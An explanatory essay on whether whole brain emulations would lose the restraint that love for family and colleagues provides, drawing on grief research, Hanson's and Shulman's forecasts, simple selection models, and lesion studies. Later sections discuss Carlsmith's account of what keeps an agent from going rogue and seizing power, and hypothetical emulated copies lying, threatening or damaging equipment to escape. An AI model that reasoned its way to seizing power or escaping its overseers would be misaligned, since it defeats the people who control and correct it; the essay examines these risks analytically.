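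People often follow the wishes of the dead. When doctors ask a family about organ donation, the relatives' belief about what the dead person wanted is the strongest predictor of their answer, according to *An Integrated Psychosocial Model of Relatives' Decision About Deceased Organ Donation (IMROD)*. The paper adds that knowing those wishes also makes a painful decision easier, and that families in some cultures follow them much less than in others. Families decide within hours or days of the death, so these decisions don't tell us whether respect for such wishes lasts.

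Interviews suggest that a loved one's influence can last for years after their death. *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning* reports on 460 adults who had lost someone to suicide. Some described the dead person as a kind of unseen role model, and one woman said she had worked hard at her studies because her friend, who had died seven years earlier, valued education. In *Perceptions of death and memory transmission among residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a schoolteacher says he asks himself what his own dead teacher would have done in his place.

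Such influence can also benefit strangers. A man in *The Experiences of Grief and Personal Growth in University Students* said his late grandmother's example had taught him not to look down on people from poor backgrounds. This works much as Hirschi thought parents restrain a child who is out of their sight, except that the man no longer has to face his grandmother afterwards.

The research may overstate how common this is, because people who feel close to the dead may be more willing to talk to researchers about them. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022) found mostly positive experiences across 15 studies but rated the two quantitative ones as poor quality. The interviews are mainly about careers and education, so they show that love can guide conduct after a death, but not how often it stops someone from doing serious harm.

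### Concern that nobody can correct

The manager's husband used to stop her partly by disagreeing with her. Once he is dead, she can only imagine what he would say, and she may imagine him agreeing. In *Reflections on Experiencing Parental Bereavement as a Young Person*, a woman whose mother died when she was 11 says that her mother would not have let her take a year out before university. She knew this and took the year out anyway. Taking a year out is harmless, but an emulation might ignore an imagined objection to a fraud just as easily.

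People can also revise what they think an absent person believes. In *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric Than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs* (2009), Nicholas Epley and colleagues had religious people argue for or against the death penalty, which shifted their own views. Their estimates of God's view shifted too, while their estimates of other people's views changed much less. Believers may assume that God holds whatever view is correct, so the study is only partly comparable to remembering a husband. But the two cases are alike in an important way, because neither God nor a dead husband speaks up to correct a misunderstanding.

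The problem would grow as her circumstances changed. Her husband had opinions about bank accounts and honesty, but he may never have thought about whether she could delete a copy of herself to save money. The longer she lived without him, the more of her decisions would concern things he never considered, and the more of his supposed advice she would have to invent. Simulated relatives would make this worse if an employer supplied their advice.

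Being cut off from loved ones may also drive someone to extreme acts, because nobody can correct her mistaken beliefs about them. The stolen copy who believes her son is in danger has a strong reason to escape, and might lie, threaten people or damage equipment to do so. Her captors could also control her by promising news of him if she robs a bank's customers. In both cases, her attachment to her son is as strong as ever and makes her more dangerous.

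Grief can have similar effects when the survivor blames someone for the death. For *The Making of a Martyr* (2006), Anne Speckhard and Khapta Akhmedova interviewed relatives and friends of 34 Chechen suicide attackers. They found that traumatic loss, often the killing of a family member, was a major part of the attackers' histories, and that many wanted revenge. But the attackers had also come under the influence of extremist groups, and many other Chechens lost relatives in the same wars without attacking anyone. So grief alone is a poor predictor of such violence, though it can give someone a motive they would otherwise lack.

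An emulation could hold a grievance of this kind against those who scanned it, sold it or kept it from its family. A living husband might have talked the manager out of revenge, and she might have listened for fear of losing him, but neither can happen if he is the person she wants to avenge.

### Breakdown

An emulation that is cut off may stop functioning. In 1994 Hanson predicted that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He meant a mind without senses or limbs, and thought that even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living. His prediction doesn't apply directly to an emulation that has a body and colleagues but no family. Haney's interviews with isolated prisoners come closer to Hanson's case, although a prisoner in isolation can still see his cell and hear the guards.

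Breaking down is different from pursuing one's aims with less restraint. A person who hears voices, can't concentrate or wants to die has less to keep him steady, but is also less able to carry out a long plan. He may still do harm, perhaps by attacking someone in a panic or by stopping work that others depend on. That harm would be harder to predict than a well-planned fraud, but probably easier to notice.

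An employer would also lose money if an emulation broke down, so it would have a reason to provide her with company, but it might have no reason to preserve her love for her family. If company were enough to keep her sane, she could keep working well while her concern for her husband slowly faded or she grew steadily angrier with him, and a check on her mental health might find nothing wrong.

High speed would leave technicians very little time to prevent a breakdown. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a year in just under nine hours. If a network fault cut it off from everyone overnight, it could spend the equivalent of a year in solitary confinement before a technician arrived in the morning. The technician might then end that run and restart the emulation from an earlier saved state. That would restore its sanity and its love for its family, but if a death had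 caused the breakdown, the emulation would have to be told about the death again.

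## New bonds among emulations, and which copies multiply

An employer who wanted to keep the pension manager sane without her family could provide her with colleagues, and she might come to love them. She would still be able to form attachments, but how far the new ones restrained her would depend on who those colleagues were.

### Teams copied together

Suppose the manager works with an analyst, a lawyer, a programmer and an auditor, all emulations running at her speed. After a good year, the employer saves all five and starts 200 copies of the team. Each copy of the manager gets her own copy of the analyst, who remembers the same jokes and the same quarrel. The copies therefore don't have to share one analyst the way a hundred copies of her had to share one son.

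In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers to routinely copy whole teams in this way. Where many firms want the same kind of work, teammates start together, end or retire together, almost never break up, and mostly socialise with one another. In more specialised work, associates coordinate less about when they start and retire. Hanson thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. Teammates might also read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states.

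Each member of the team also belongs to a clan, Hanson's word for all the emulations copied from one original. He predicts that emulations would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. A clan would borrow money, bargain over wages and accept legal liability as a unit. It could also coach its members through a voice in their heads, drawing on statistics about how similar copies had fared.

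Emulations would give most of their everyday affection to their team. Hanson expects them to feel so secure in their clan that they put their energy into their job and the people they work with. Clans would bond better if their members seldom met, and social gatherings would usually include only one member of each clan, to avoid complications. The manager would therefore find her friends, and any second husband, in other clans. If she found nobody, she could turn to an emulation who lets anyone copy him as a partner. Hanson thinks such "open-source" lovers would set a minimum standard for everyone else's relationships.

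Ordinary humans in this picture can no longer earn wages, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks even as its total value grows quickly. Hanson writes that they are "objects of em gratitude, but not respect". The engineer's daughter would be one of them. Her father's colleagues might be thankful that humans had built the first emulations but see no reason to ask her opinion.

When the manager runs at high speed, her teammates could hold her accountable in a way her husband couldn't. The auditor works beside her at the same speed and understands the accounts. But he will end or retire when she does, and his employer will copy him again only if the team does well. If a fraud made the team look successful, he would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and nobody on the team would know the ten thousand people whose savings she manages.

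### What Hanson derives and what he assumes

Hanson forecasts that emulations would tend to be married, because employers would copy productive people, and productive workers today are more often married, religious, conscientious and agreeable than others. The correlation may not carry over to emulations. If marriage makes people work better because a spouse shares the housework, it would not help an emulation that has no housework. If marriage is only a sign of a steady character, employers could select for the character and ignore the marriage. Even if the forecast is right that emulations would have spouses, those spouses may well be colleagues, and the forecast doesn't cover whether emulations would keep the spouse they had before the scan.

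The prediction about clans extends a pattern seen among relatives today to copies, which nobody has observed. Relatives often trust each other more than strangers do, and copies are more alike than any relatives. But identical twins don't both remember marrying the same man, so they have never had to settle which of them should go home to him. Their closeness is some evidence that copies would get on, but it doesn't indicate how copies would handle that dispute.

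Hanson's account of teams is mostly economic reasoning. He argues that training one group that works well together and copying it is cheaper than training thousands of groups. This seems right if employers can copy whoever they like, which the book assumes, along with competitive markets and little regulation. Hanson says he assumes that emulations are cheap, applies standard findings from several sciences, and picks values for the unknowns that are either likely or simple to work with.

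For humans, Hanson relies on an analogy with retired people, whom workers rarely kill or rob although they no longer produce anything. The analogy leaves out that most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. An emulation can't expect to become human, but it may expect to retire to a slow speed. It would then depend on much the same property laws as the engineer's daughter, which would give it a selfish reason to uphold them. Hanson says outcomes for humans are harder to predict than the rest because humans are marginal to the economy he describes.

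In a passage of his book reproduced by Econlib, an economics website, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". The second assumption fits poorly with his account of clans, which bargain over wages together and would gain by limiting their own numbers. But one clan couldn't keep wages up if others would do the same work for less.

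An article on the same website, Econlib (2016), argues that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence needed to support his extraordinary claim that the economy would double every month. The predictions about teams and clans could be right even if growth were much slower, but families and governments would then have more time to respond.

### Copies who would die for one another

A clan might become what Carl Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), written while he was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman argues that competition would favour such groups.

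Shulman first considers what employers would gain from emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. People work much better at some moments than at others, depending on tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulated lawyer's state at her best moment, start a copy from it whenever a short task came in, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. But it requires enormous numbers of deletions, and a copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

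He expects even larger gains from experiments. A firm could teach a subject to a million copies of one person in different ways, use the copies who learned best as templates for the next generation, and delete the others. It could also alter the emulations' brains. Most alterations would leave them impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Here too, the method works only if the rejected copies accept deletion or someone forces it on them.

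Self-sacrifice would also make copies easier to trust. An employer could test one saved state thoroughly, by staging temptations and observing the running software, and every copy made from it would start with the same loyalties. The copies might drift apart later, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that happened.

Shulman thinks several beliefs could lead someone to agree to this. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of survival might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't ask about two copies alive at the same time, so it only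 partly supports him.

Other people might think that deletion is death but accept it for something they value more. Shulman's example is a soldier willing to die for her country. She might be willing to do so "a hundred million times", as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

The soldier still has her attachments. If she has a daughter, she may love her as much as any mother does, but she can accept death more easily because another copy will go home to the girl. Copy 57 reasoned the same way about prison. The soldier's love no longer limits how much danger she will accept. If all the members of a superorganism were copies of a devoted mother, their shared aim could even be the welfare of one child. The superorganism would be selfless, well coordinated and possibly very dangerous to anyone who threatened the child.

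Training could make copies more loyal to each other than they are at first. Shulman considers an emulation, A, who cares only about her own future selves and creates two copies, B and C. A cares equally about both, so her wishes are best satisfied if B and C also care equally about each other. If they cared only about themselves, B might rob C. A therefore has a selfish reason to make her descendants less selfish than she is.

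The last part of the argument concerns the market. If a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs, people will keep starting copies until wages fall and hardware rents rise to the same level. At that point, a group that works even slightly better can outbid the others for hardware, and emulations who insist on surviving as individuals can no longer pay for the computers they run on. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

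A government could forbid the practice, but Shulman expects that a country allowing it would outgrow the others and perhaps disarm them. He also thinks such a country would take greater risks. If it could destroy an enemy in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants, people who care about themselves would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would replace its lost members from saved states, and Shulman writes that the losses would be no worse for its members than ordinary daily deletions.

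His example leaves out humans living in the attacking country, who have no saved states. A copy who still loved her biological son would have a strong reason to oppose the attack, while one who loved only other emulations would have much less reason. Hanson points out that emulations would still fear the destruction of property, even if they didn't fear death. That gives a superorganism some reason for caution, though it could rebuild lost hardware, whereas the son's death would be permanent.

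Shulman sees benefits in superorganisms as well as dangers. They could police a treaty on dangerous technology, for example, by posting copies from each side in joint inspection teams. But a tyrant could also use their uniform loyalty to staff a police force as large as the rest of the population. Because the outcome depends heavily on which people are copied, Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence.

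### Contracts instead of devotion

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replies that sharing values takes considerable resources and that emulations could get most of the benefit without it. He observes that successful species and organisations share values closely on a small scale, such as within one brain or one firm, and much less across a nation. If sharing values took as few resources and were as useful as Shulman supposes, we would expect to see more of it.

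One drawback is that the single saved state that does best on average may do each particular job worse than a copy who has spent years on it, and there may be no way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind. But if an employer lets copies specialise, their circumstances differ and their values can drift apart along with their skills. Finding and removing these differences would be costly. Hanson adds that evolution has already shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction could damage something else, such as their mental agility.

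Hanson thinks that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee cooperation. A reader commenting on his post adds that if every copy believes the individual comes first, the copies share a value but still have no reason to die for each other. On their first morning, for example, the hundred copies of the pension manager all want to go home to her son, but only one of them can.

Hanson then argues that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough on their land, and nobody needed to make them devoted to a common cause. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Employers would favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, but these people would need far less loyalty than Shulman's superorganisms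 demand. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and Hanson thinks applying it within a clan too would cost little extra.

This reply is persuasive about large groups but less convincing about the moment when a copy's money runs out. The person who signed thought that someone else would be deleted, and the copy in Karnofsky's sketch felt differently once she was the one in the hotel room. If many copies refused to go, their employer would have to pay to force them, an expense that a superorganism avoids. Hanson's later book avoids some of this difficulty by predicting that emulations won't see the end of a short-lived copy as death, only as something they choose not to remember. In that book, most emulations are temporary copies. So both men expect people to accept their own deletion on a vast scale, and they differ mainly about whether this requires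 devotion to a group.

A superorganism has reason to discourage any love that competes with its shared aims, including the manager's love for her family. A contract leaves her free to love whoever she likes in her own time, but she has to pay for that time, and a copy who spends less time on her family can charge less for her work.

### Selection without a change of heart

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined where such competition could lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy friendship, humour, love, art and raising children partly because ancestors with those inclinations left more descendants. Bostrom saw no guarantee that the same inclinations would be an advantage among uploads that could copy themselves freely. The most successful might do nothing but work. He also imagined minds handing over one mental function after another to specialised software, until nobody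 was left who could enjoy anything.

Bostrom considered the reply that some pleasures would survive because they advertise ability, as a talent for jokes may do. Such displays work because they are hard to fake, but inspecting someone's software directly might show the same ability with less effort. He concluded that evolution can't be trusted to preserve what people value, and that only some form of global coordination could reliably control it, though he didn't claim that the bleak outcome was certain.

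Hanson is more optimistic about the capacity to bond. He thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to remove a major human capacity without breaking others, and he expects the features that support social life, or that humans share with most mammals, to last longest. But he expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. If he is right, emulations would keep forming friendships and marriages, but might have fewer attachments like the engineer's to his daughter.

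A population can change in this way even if no one stops loving anyone. Suppose two structural engineers are equally good at their job, but one is the devoted father and the other has no close ties outside work. Employers run copies of both, and at the end of each calendar week they start new copies of each in proportion to what the last ones earned, so each week is one generation. The father's copies spend 2 per cent of their working time on visits and letters and earn 2 per cent less, so their number falls by 2 per cent per generation relative to the other engineer's copies.

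If 99 per cent of the copies are the father's at the start, then after n generations the number of his copies for each copy of the other man is

99 × 0.98ⁿ

After 100 generations, the father's copies still make up 93 per cent of the total. They fall to half after about 227 generations and to 1 per cent after about 455. The result depends heavily on the cost:

| Cost of attachment per generation | Generations until half are attached | Generations until 1 per cent are attached |
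|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 2% | 227 | 455 |
| 10% | 44 | 87 |

Every copy of the father keeps loving his daughter, so a psychologist who tested each copy every week would find nothing wrong. But an engineer chosen at random in the first week would almost certainly be a devoted father, and one chosen nine years later almost certainly would not.

The length of a generation matters as much as the cost. Hanson extrapolates roughly from the length of earlier eras that the age of emulations might last only a year or two. If employers decided every week for two years, the father would end up with about 92 per cent of the copies, but if they decided every day, he would have about 4 in 100,000.

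Attachments can also raise output. Suppose that having close friends at work makes an engineer 3 per cent more productive, whether or not he has a daughter. A father with such friends would then produce about 1 per cent more than a man with neither, and his copies would slowly outnumber the other man's. Copies of a man with the friends but no daughter would outnumber both. Selection therefore favours the attachments that reduce output least. A colleague lives at the same speed, cares about the same project and can be copied along with the rest of the team, whereas the daughter lives more slowly and the project has to stop for her.

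The example assumes that the two men are otherwise equal, but real people would differ in other ways too. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. If the devoted father were 30 per cent better at his job than anyone else, employers would copy him despite the time he spends on Sunday dinners. With so few originals, the attachments emulations start with would depend a good deal on whom those thousand people happened to love. An employer might also prefer a father because he has more to lose from a scandal.

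However, selection could be much faster than the table suggests. If competition held wages exactly at the cost of hardware, a copy who earned 2 per cent less couldn't pay his rent, and every copy of the father would disappear at once. Hanson estimates only that most wages would be within about a factor of four of that cost, so a father might be able to afford his visits. Shulman's superorganisms could also afford the visits if they limited their numbers to keep profits high, but they would have to want to spend the profits that way.

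Employers may also change the population by choosing whom to scan. Hanson expects them to start with people at the height of their careers, many of whom would have a spouse and children, and later to scan young people, who learn better. A typical 18-year-old loves her parents and perhaps her brother, but has no children. If her clan later outgrew the engineer's, parents would make up a smaller share of the emulations, even though none of them had stopped caring about their children.

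Something similar could happen within one clan. An employer might keep two saved states of the engineer, one from his first week and one from 20 subjective years later, when he rarely thought of his daughter. If the employer ran the later state more often, thousands of copies would inherit a loss of feeling that had happened in only one. The daughter could still find a copy who loved her as he always had if someone paid to run the earlier state.

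### Whether a clan's loyalty protects outsiders

An emulation's clan might replace some of the restraint lost with her old attachments, since copies have reason to stop a theft that would harm them all. But Hanson predicts that clans would discourage arguments between members to preserve unity. The manager's husband restrained her by being willing to argue, and a clan that avoids disagreements may be slow to tell her that she is wrong.

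Hanson's writing about human clans is not encouraging either. In his blog post *Beware Extended Family*, he concludes that strong families tend to benefit their own members and harm society, with less trust, fairness and rule of law. By the figures he quotes, marriages between cousins, one sign of close-knit clans, make up 0.2 per cent of marriages in the United States, 38.4 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and a majority in Niger, Pakistan and Sudan. Countries with strong clans differ from others in many other ways, such as wealth and history, so these comparisons can't show how much of the harm the clans cause. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson adds that the industrial economy had to suppress family clans because it needed people to change jobs, move house and treat strangers fairly.

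Hanson writes that favouritism within clans would trouble emulations more than family favouritism troubles people now, and that they would need strong policies against it. An inspector assessing a copy from her own clan, who remembers the same childhood, would find it harder to be impartial than a mayor whose brother wants a contract.

### How loyalty and hostility could evolve together

Loyalty could endanger outsiders more directly if it came with hostility towards them. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how early humans could have evolved both altruism, which they treated as helping one's own group in ways that leave oneself worse off, and parochialism, or hostility towards other groups. Each trait is puzzling on its own because a person with neither usually does better than a person with one or both.

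The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 adults. Each simulated person was either altruistic or not, and parochial or tolerant, and inherited the two traits separately from two parents. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 shared by the whole group, so he got back less than a tenth of what he gave up. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of another group, which parochial people missed. Only people who were both parochial and altruistic would fight.

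In each generation of the model, every group met another. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other were fighters, and everyone else was tolerant. The chance of a hostile meeting would be 76 per cent. The chance that a hostile meeting led to war equalled the difference between the two shares of fighters, here 20 per cent, because evenly matched groups avoided fighting. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side died. If the stronger group won, half of the weaker group's survivors would also die, and the winners' children would take over the losers' land.

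Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, the figures were two-thirds and three-quarters. The population occasionally switched from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread without the other. Altruists who weren't hostile lost out to selfish members of their own group, and hostile people who weren't altruistic gave up the benefits of peace without winning any wars. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War* explains that groups that attacked together won food and territory, and so raised more children.

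Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for these traits exist, and claimed only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together. They also noted that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override people's hostility toward outsiders.

Others have questioned the history behind the model. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg, in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers. More than half had a single killer, and most arose from personal quarrels, accidents and similar causes rather than war between groups. If early humans lived like this, war may have been too rare to shape their character. Choi and Bowles can reply that their warlike condition needed deaths of only about 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of the estimate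 they took from archaeology and ethnography. But both sides draw on evidence from recent hunter-gatherers, who may be a poor guide to the distant past.

Experiments also suggest that people can favour their own group without wanting to hurt another. In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008), Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv gave players money that they could keep or contribute to either of two funds. Both funds helped the player's group, but one also took money from a rival group. Players who contributed almost always chose the fund that left the rivals alone. This counts against the idea that loyalty automatically brings hostility, though the stakes were small and the groups had no history of conflict.

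Loyalty and hostility could occur together more often in emulated clans than in the simulated groups. A copy inherits the whole mind, including both traits, whereas the simulated children often inherited only one. Nobody can move into a clan from outside, and Choi and Bowles found that less migration between groups led to more parochial altruists and more deaths in war. A clan would also have few selfish members to take advantage of the loyal ones, because all its members started as the same person.

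But loyalty among emulations wouldn't need war to spread. The simulation was designed so that altruism could spread only through conquest. In Shulman's market, employers would run loyal copies more often because those copies are productive. Hostility wouldn't make them more valuable, and could well make them less so, since a clan that distrusts all others is hard to employ in a mixed team.

Those mixed teams may be the best protection in Hanson's picture. The manager's closest friends belong to other clans, so a conflict between her clan and the analyst's would set her against someone she loves. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in the 1950s that such ties restrain feuds because each side includes people with relatives on the other, but later comparisons between societies have given the idea only mixed support. Humans would have no such friends on the teams. If two clans fought, the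 engineer's daughter would belong to neither, and her safety would depend partly on whether either side still ran copies of her father.

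## Whether a person without attachments becomes a maximizer

Suppose an emulated person lost every close tie, including his love for his family, his friendships on his team, and his special loyalty to his clan, and formed no new ones. The last step of the argument about attachments is that he would be more dangerous than the original. A stronger claim is that he would become a maximizer, with one open-ended goal and no independent concern for anything else.

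### What a maximizer needs

The usual example of a maximizer is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any ill will toward them. To become something like this, the structural engineer would need a goal he could never finish, such as building as many bridges as possible, and he would have to pursue it for centuries without losing interest. Nothing else could matter to him for its own sake, so he would rest, keep promises or treat colleagues well only if doing so led to more bridges.

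A person who stops loving his daughter loses something that mattered to him for its own sake. But this doesn't give him an open-ended goal or the persistence to pursue one. Most of his other concerns would remain. He might still enjoy music, hate cruelty to animals, and refuse to approve a design he thought unsafe.

One reply is that the person may have had an open-ended goal all along. Most people want at least one thing they could always have more of, such as knowledge or admiration. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly expect an advanced AI to have many preferences, at least one of which has no limit, so that it could always do a little better by using more matter and energy.

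In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers that an agent can want more power and still not try to seize it. He sorts the motives involved into four kinds. Ambition is how much the agent wants the power it could get by going rogue. Satisfaction is how content it is with its best option without going rogue. Inhibition is its reluctance to use the means that going rogue requires, and failure aversion is its wish to avoid what would happen if the attempt failed. An open-ended desire gives an agent some ambition, but the other three motives may outweigh it.

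The engineer's love for his daughter probably contributed to all three of those other motives. It made an ordinary life satisfying, made some acts unthinkable, and gave him something to lose. If his love faded, he would have less to hold him back but no more ambition than before.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect these motives because they imagine an AI that could take over with almost no risk, and in so many ways that scruples about some of them would hardly matter. But the engineer is no cleverer than his original was, and his employer can switch off the computer he runs on. A clan of a million fast copies would be closer to the position of the AI they imagine.

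A person without attachments might also reason his way into having a single goal. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. Some theorists infer from such examples that a sufficiently intelligent agent would make its preferences consistent and so come to maximize a single quantity. Carlsmith is sceptical, because a man who refuses to lie both today and tomorrow need not have circular preferences on either day. Carlsmith also thinks the losses from imperfect consistency may be small, and that someone who wants to succeed may gain more from a class in public speaking than from making his preferences more consistent.

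Being consistent wouldn't make the engineer care about fewer things. He could rank every combination of music, honesty and bridges without contradicting himself and still care about all three.

### What losing attachments is more likely to produce

Some people who lose what they love most stop wanting much. If Williams was right that people's deepest commitments keep them going, an engineer who had lost those commitments would have less reason to do anything, including building bridges.

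A medical case suggests that persistence depends on feeling. In *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (1985), Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant, EVR, who lost parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a business venture, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. He could take hours to decide where to eat. Damasio later argued that such patients decide badly because they no longer feel which options are good or bad. The surgery may also have damaged EVR's ability to plan, so his case can't show what losing attachments alone would do.

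People with psychopathic traits often have shallow attachments without the brain damage EVR had. Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, a standard clinical measure, includes callousness and shallow emotion, but also impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Those last two traits are nearly the opposite of what a maximizer needs. But Hare developed the checklist mainly with prisoners, so it may not accurately describe those who plan well enough to stay out of prison.

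A person without close ties might also be simply self-interested. He can still want comfort, safety and status, and he has fewer people to spend his money on. For most selfish people, more money eventually adds little to their lives. That point might come much later for an emulation, because he could spend the money on hardware to live longer, run faster or make more copies of himself. But someone who hopes to live for thousands of years also has a great deal to lose, so he has a reason to avoid fights he might not win.

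The engineer could also become absorbed in his work, which is the outcome that looks most like maximizing from outside. But absorption is usually a love of doing something well, and that love limits what a person wants. An engineer who loves good bridges wouldn't want a million bad ones. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős never married, owned little more than would fit in a suitcase, and wrote about 1,500 papers. He also gave away most of the money he earned, worked with hundreds of friends, and was devoted to his mother. An absorbed emulation seems more likely to harm people by neglecting them than by attacking them.

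Perhaps the most likely outcome is that he soon forms new attachments. Losing particular people leaves the ability to bond mostly intact, and a lonely person has a strong motive to use it. The person imagined at the start, who loses every attachment and forms no new ones, would need to have some additional damage or a very unusual character.

### Someone who already has a cause

The worry is much more plausible if a person had a grand goal before the scan and her family was the main thing restraining her. Suppose the pension manager believes that preventing malaria deaths matters most, and considers giving her clients' savings to that cause. Suppose also that we could measure her reasons against the theft on a single scale, with her conscience counting for 5, her fear of prison for 3, and her family for 4, a total of 12. Without her family, the total would be 8.

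| Strength of the cause | With her family (12 against) | Without her family (8 against) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 | Refuses | Steals |
| 14 | Steals | Steals |

These numbers are invented, and real reasons don't add up so neatly. But the example shows that losing her attachments changes what she does only if her cause is strong enough to overcome her other restraints, but not strong enough to overcome those restraints and her family together. Most people have no cause strong enough to overcome their other restraints. A few fanatics may have causes so strong that a family couldn't restrain them. If employers happened to copy someone between these two groups, thousands of copies might change their conduct for the same reason.

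An impartial cause is especially likely to have no limit. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* compares utilitarianism with the paperclip machine because each would, in theory, replace existing people with one favoured pattern. Hardly any utilitarians want to do this. But a man who accepts the theory and refuses mainly because he loves his wife may have less reason to refuse if he stops loving her.

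Zell Kravinsky argues against putting family first. The philosopher Peter Singer reports in *What Should a Billionaire Give — and What Should You?* (2006) that Kravinsky gave almost all of his $45 million property fortune to charity and then gave a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky put the risk of dying from the operation at about 1 in 4,000, and reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times that of someone who would die without it.

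AI Frontiers quotes him saying that he "would not let many children die so my kids could live". It also reports that Singer admires Paul Farmer, a doctor who thought that being fonder of his own daughter than of other people's children showed a lack of empathy.

Kravinsky's wife opposed the kidney donation, according to Ian Parker's profile *The Gift* (2004), and he went ahead anyway. So his attachment did not restrain him when it conflicted with his cause. But he gave away his own money and kidney, and Singer says he kept the family home and enough for his family's ordinary expenses. Farmer treated poor patients in Haiti for decades. Neither man robbed anyone to help more people, although either could probably have argued for it. Two admired philanthropists are a biased sample, because a man who had stolen for the greater good would be less likely to appear in a book about giving.

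### Whether weak partiality and ruthlessness go together

Psychologists have studied this question mainly with sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by killing one. A utilitarian would generally accept the killing, but most other people find it repugnant if they have to do it with their own hands.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. The patients had roughly normal intelligence, but relatives and a clinician described severe losses of empathy, guilt and embarrassment in nearly all of them. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

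The groups gave similar answers to most scenarios but differed on 13 difficult ones, such as whether to smother one's baby to save several people. The patients' odds of accepting the killing were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person had a 40 per cent chance of accepting, a patient would have a 76 per cent chance.

However, the patients rejected every harmful act in eight easier scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving more lives, and relied on them when they had no strong feeling about the act. If so, someone who lost social emotion would not automatically become selfish, but might become readier to hurt one person to help many, which is what people fear from an emulation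 with a grand cause.

The pension manager's fraud is a different kind of case. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such patients, reports that they typically judge dilemmas about matters such as tax fraud much as other people do, but answer differently when someone would have to cause serious bodily harm directly. Brain damage in general doesn't explain the difference, since *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, made patients less willing to accept killing in the difficult scenarios.

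Researchers disagree about why the frontal patients answered as they did. A popular theory is that emotion turns people against such killings, while deliberate reasoning leads people to favour them. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the objection that the patients' injuries included an area responsible, in this theory, for the reasoning, so they should have accepted fewer killings, not more.

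The patients also did not have to act on their answers. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts the dilemmas with a game played for real money, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In this game, patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, seemingly out of anger. A maximizer of money would have accepted those offers, because even an unfair share was better than nothing.

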